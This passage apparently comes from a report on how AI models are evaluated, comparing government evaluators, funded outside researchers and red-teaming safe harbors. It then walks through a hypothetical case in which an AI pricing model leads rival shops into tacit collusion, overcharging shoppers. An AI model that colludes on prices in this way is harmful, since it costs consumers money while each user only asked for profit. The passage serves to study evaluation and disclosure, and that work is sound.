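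Government evaluators can have larger budgets and, if the law allows, a right to see unreleased models. Britain's AI Security Institute helped run the study of political persuasion with almost 77,000 participants, which few university departments could have afforded. The researchers published the study. Intelligence agencies are less suitable evaluators because they may want to use what they find. A government evaluator may also stay silent about a model that ministers want released.

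Funded outside access would give researchers money and permission to test models without waiting for an invitation. OpenAI already offers credits through a researcher access programme, and Anthropic has offered economists grants of up to $50,000. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that companies also promise not to sue or ban researchers who test models in good faith. Outside researchers are the most likely to ask questions nobody at the company has thought of, but they usually can't study a model before release. Funding is also short, and the Paris Peace Forum (2026), writing about AI and cybersecurity, found research funding split between governments and philanthropies, with no shared record of what is funded.

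The best arrangement probably differs by field. Cryptanalysis needs a small panel that can keep a secret. Persuasion needs an evaluator that can pay for large experiments. Economics needs many outside researchers, because simulated markets are cheap to run and their results depend heavily on how they are set up.

### A hypothetical finding in economics

An economist might suspect that two shops in the same town will charge more if both let the same AI model set their prices. This idea might pass through the stages as follows.

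1. **Imagining the harm.** The economist raises the idea as a member of a red-teaming network. A tester who looked only for requests to fix prices would miss it, because each shop just asks for higher profits.
2. **Building a test.** The economist simulates a product with a competitive price of £10.00. Shops using ordinary pricing software charge £10.40, and shops using the model charge £11.00. The uplift is therefore 60p, not £1.00.
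3. **Checking the result.** A second team reruns 30 markets with different demand and with amounts in pence instead of pounds. Prices stay above £10.40 in 18 of them, but a forced price cut brings retaliation in only 12. The team reports that the model colludes in 40% of markets and sometimes overcharges for other reasons.
4. **Deciding disclosure.** No one can issue a patch to the market. The economist tells the AI company, which can change the model, and the competition authority, which can watch for the pattern. Publishing the instructions would give little away if ordinary ones have the same effect, so the team publishes everything after a short delay.
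5. **Advising on deployment.** The company's advisers suggest changing the model's default instructions and warning customers. The shops pay the company and shoppers don't, so it has a financial reason to do nothing.

Delay at any stage costs shoppers money. If they spend £500 million a year in the affected shops at the old prices, and the full 60p rise applied in all those shops, shoppers would pay about £29 million a year more for the same goods. A three-month check would cost them about £7 million. But acting at once on a result that later failed would deprive honest shops of a useful tool.

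The economist can't make the company act, and the leading developers have no threshold for economic harm that would require it to. The competition authority might be able to force it to act, but would need data on real prices, not just a simulation. The data could come from comparing towns where both shops use the model with towns where only one does, much as economists studied German petrol stations.
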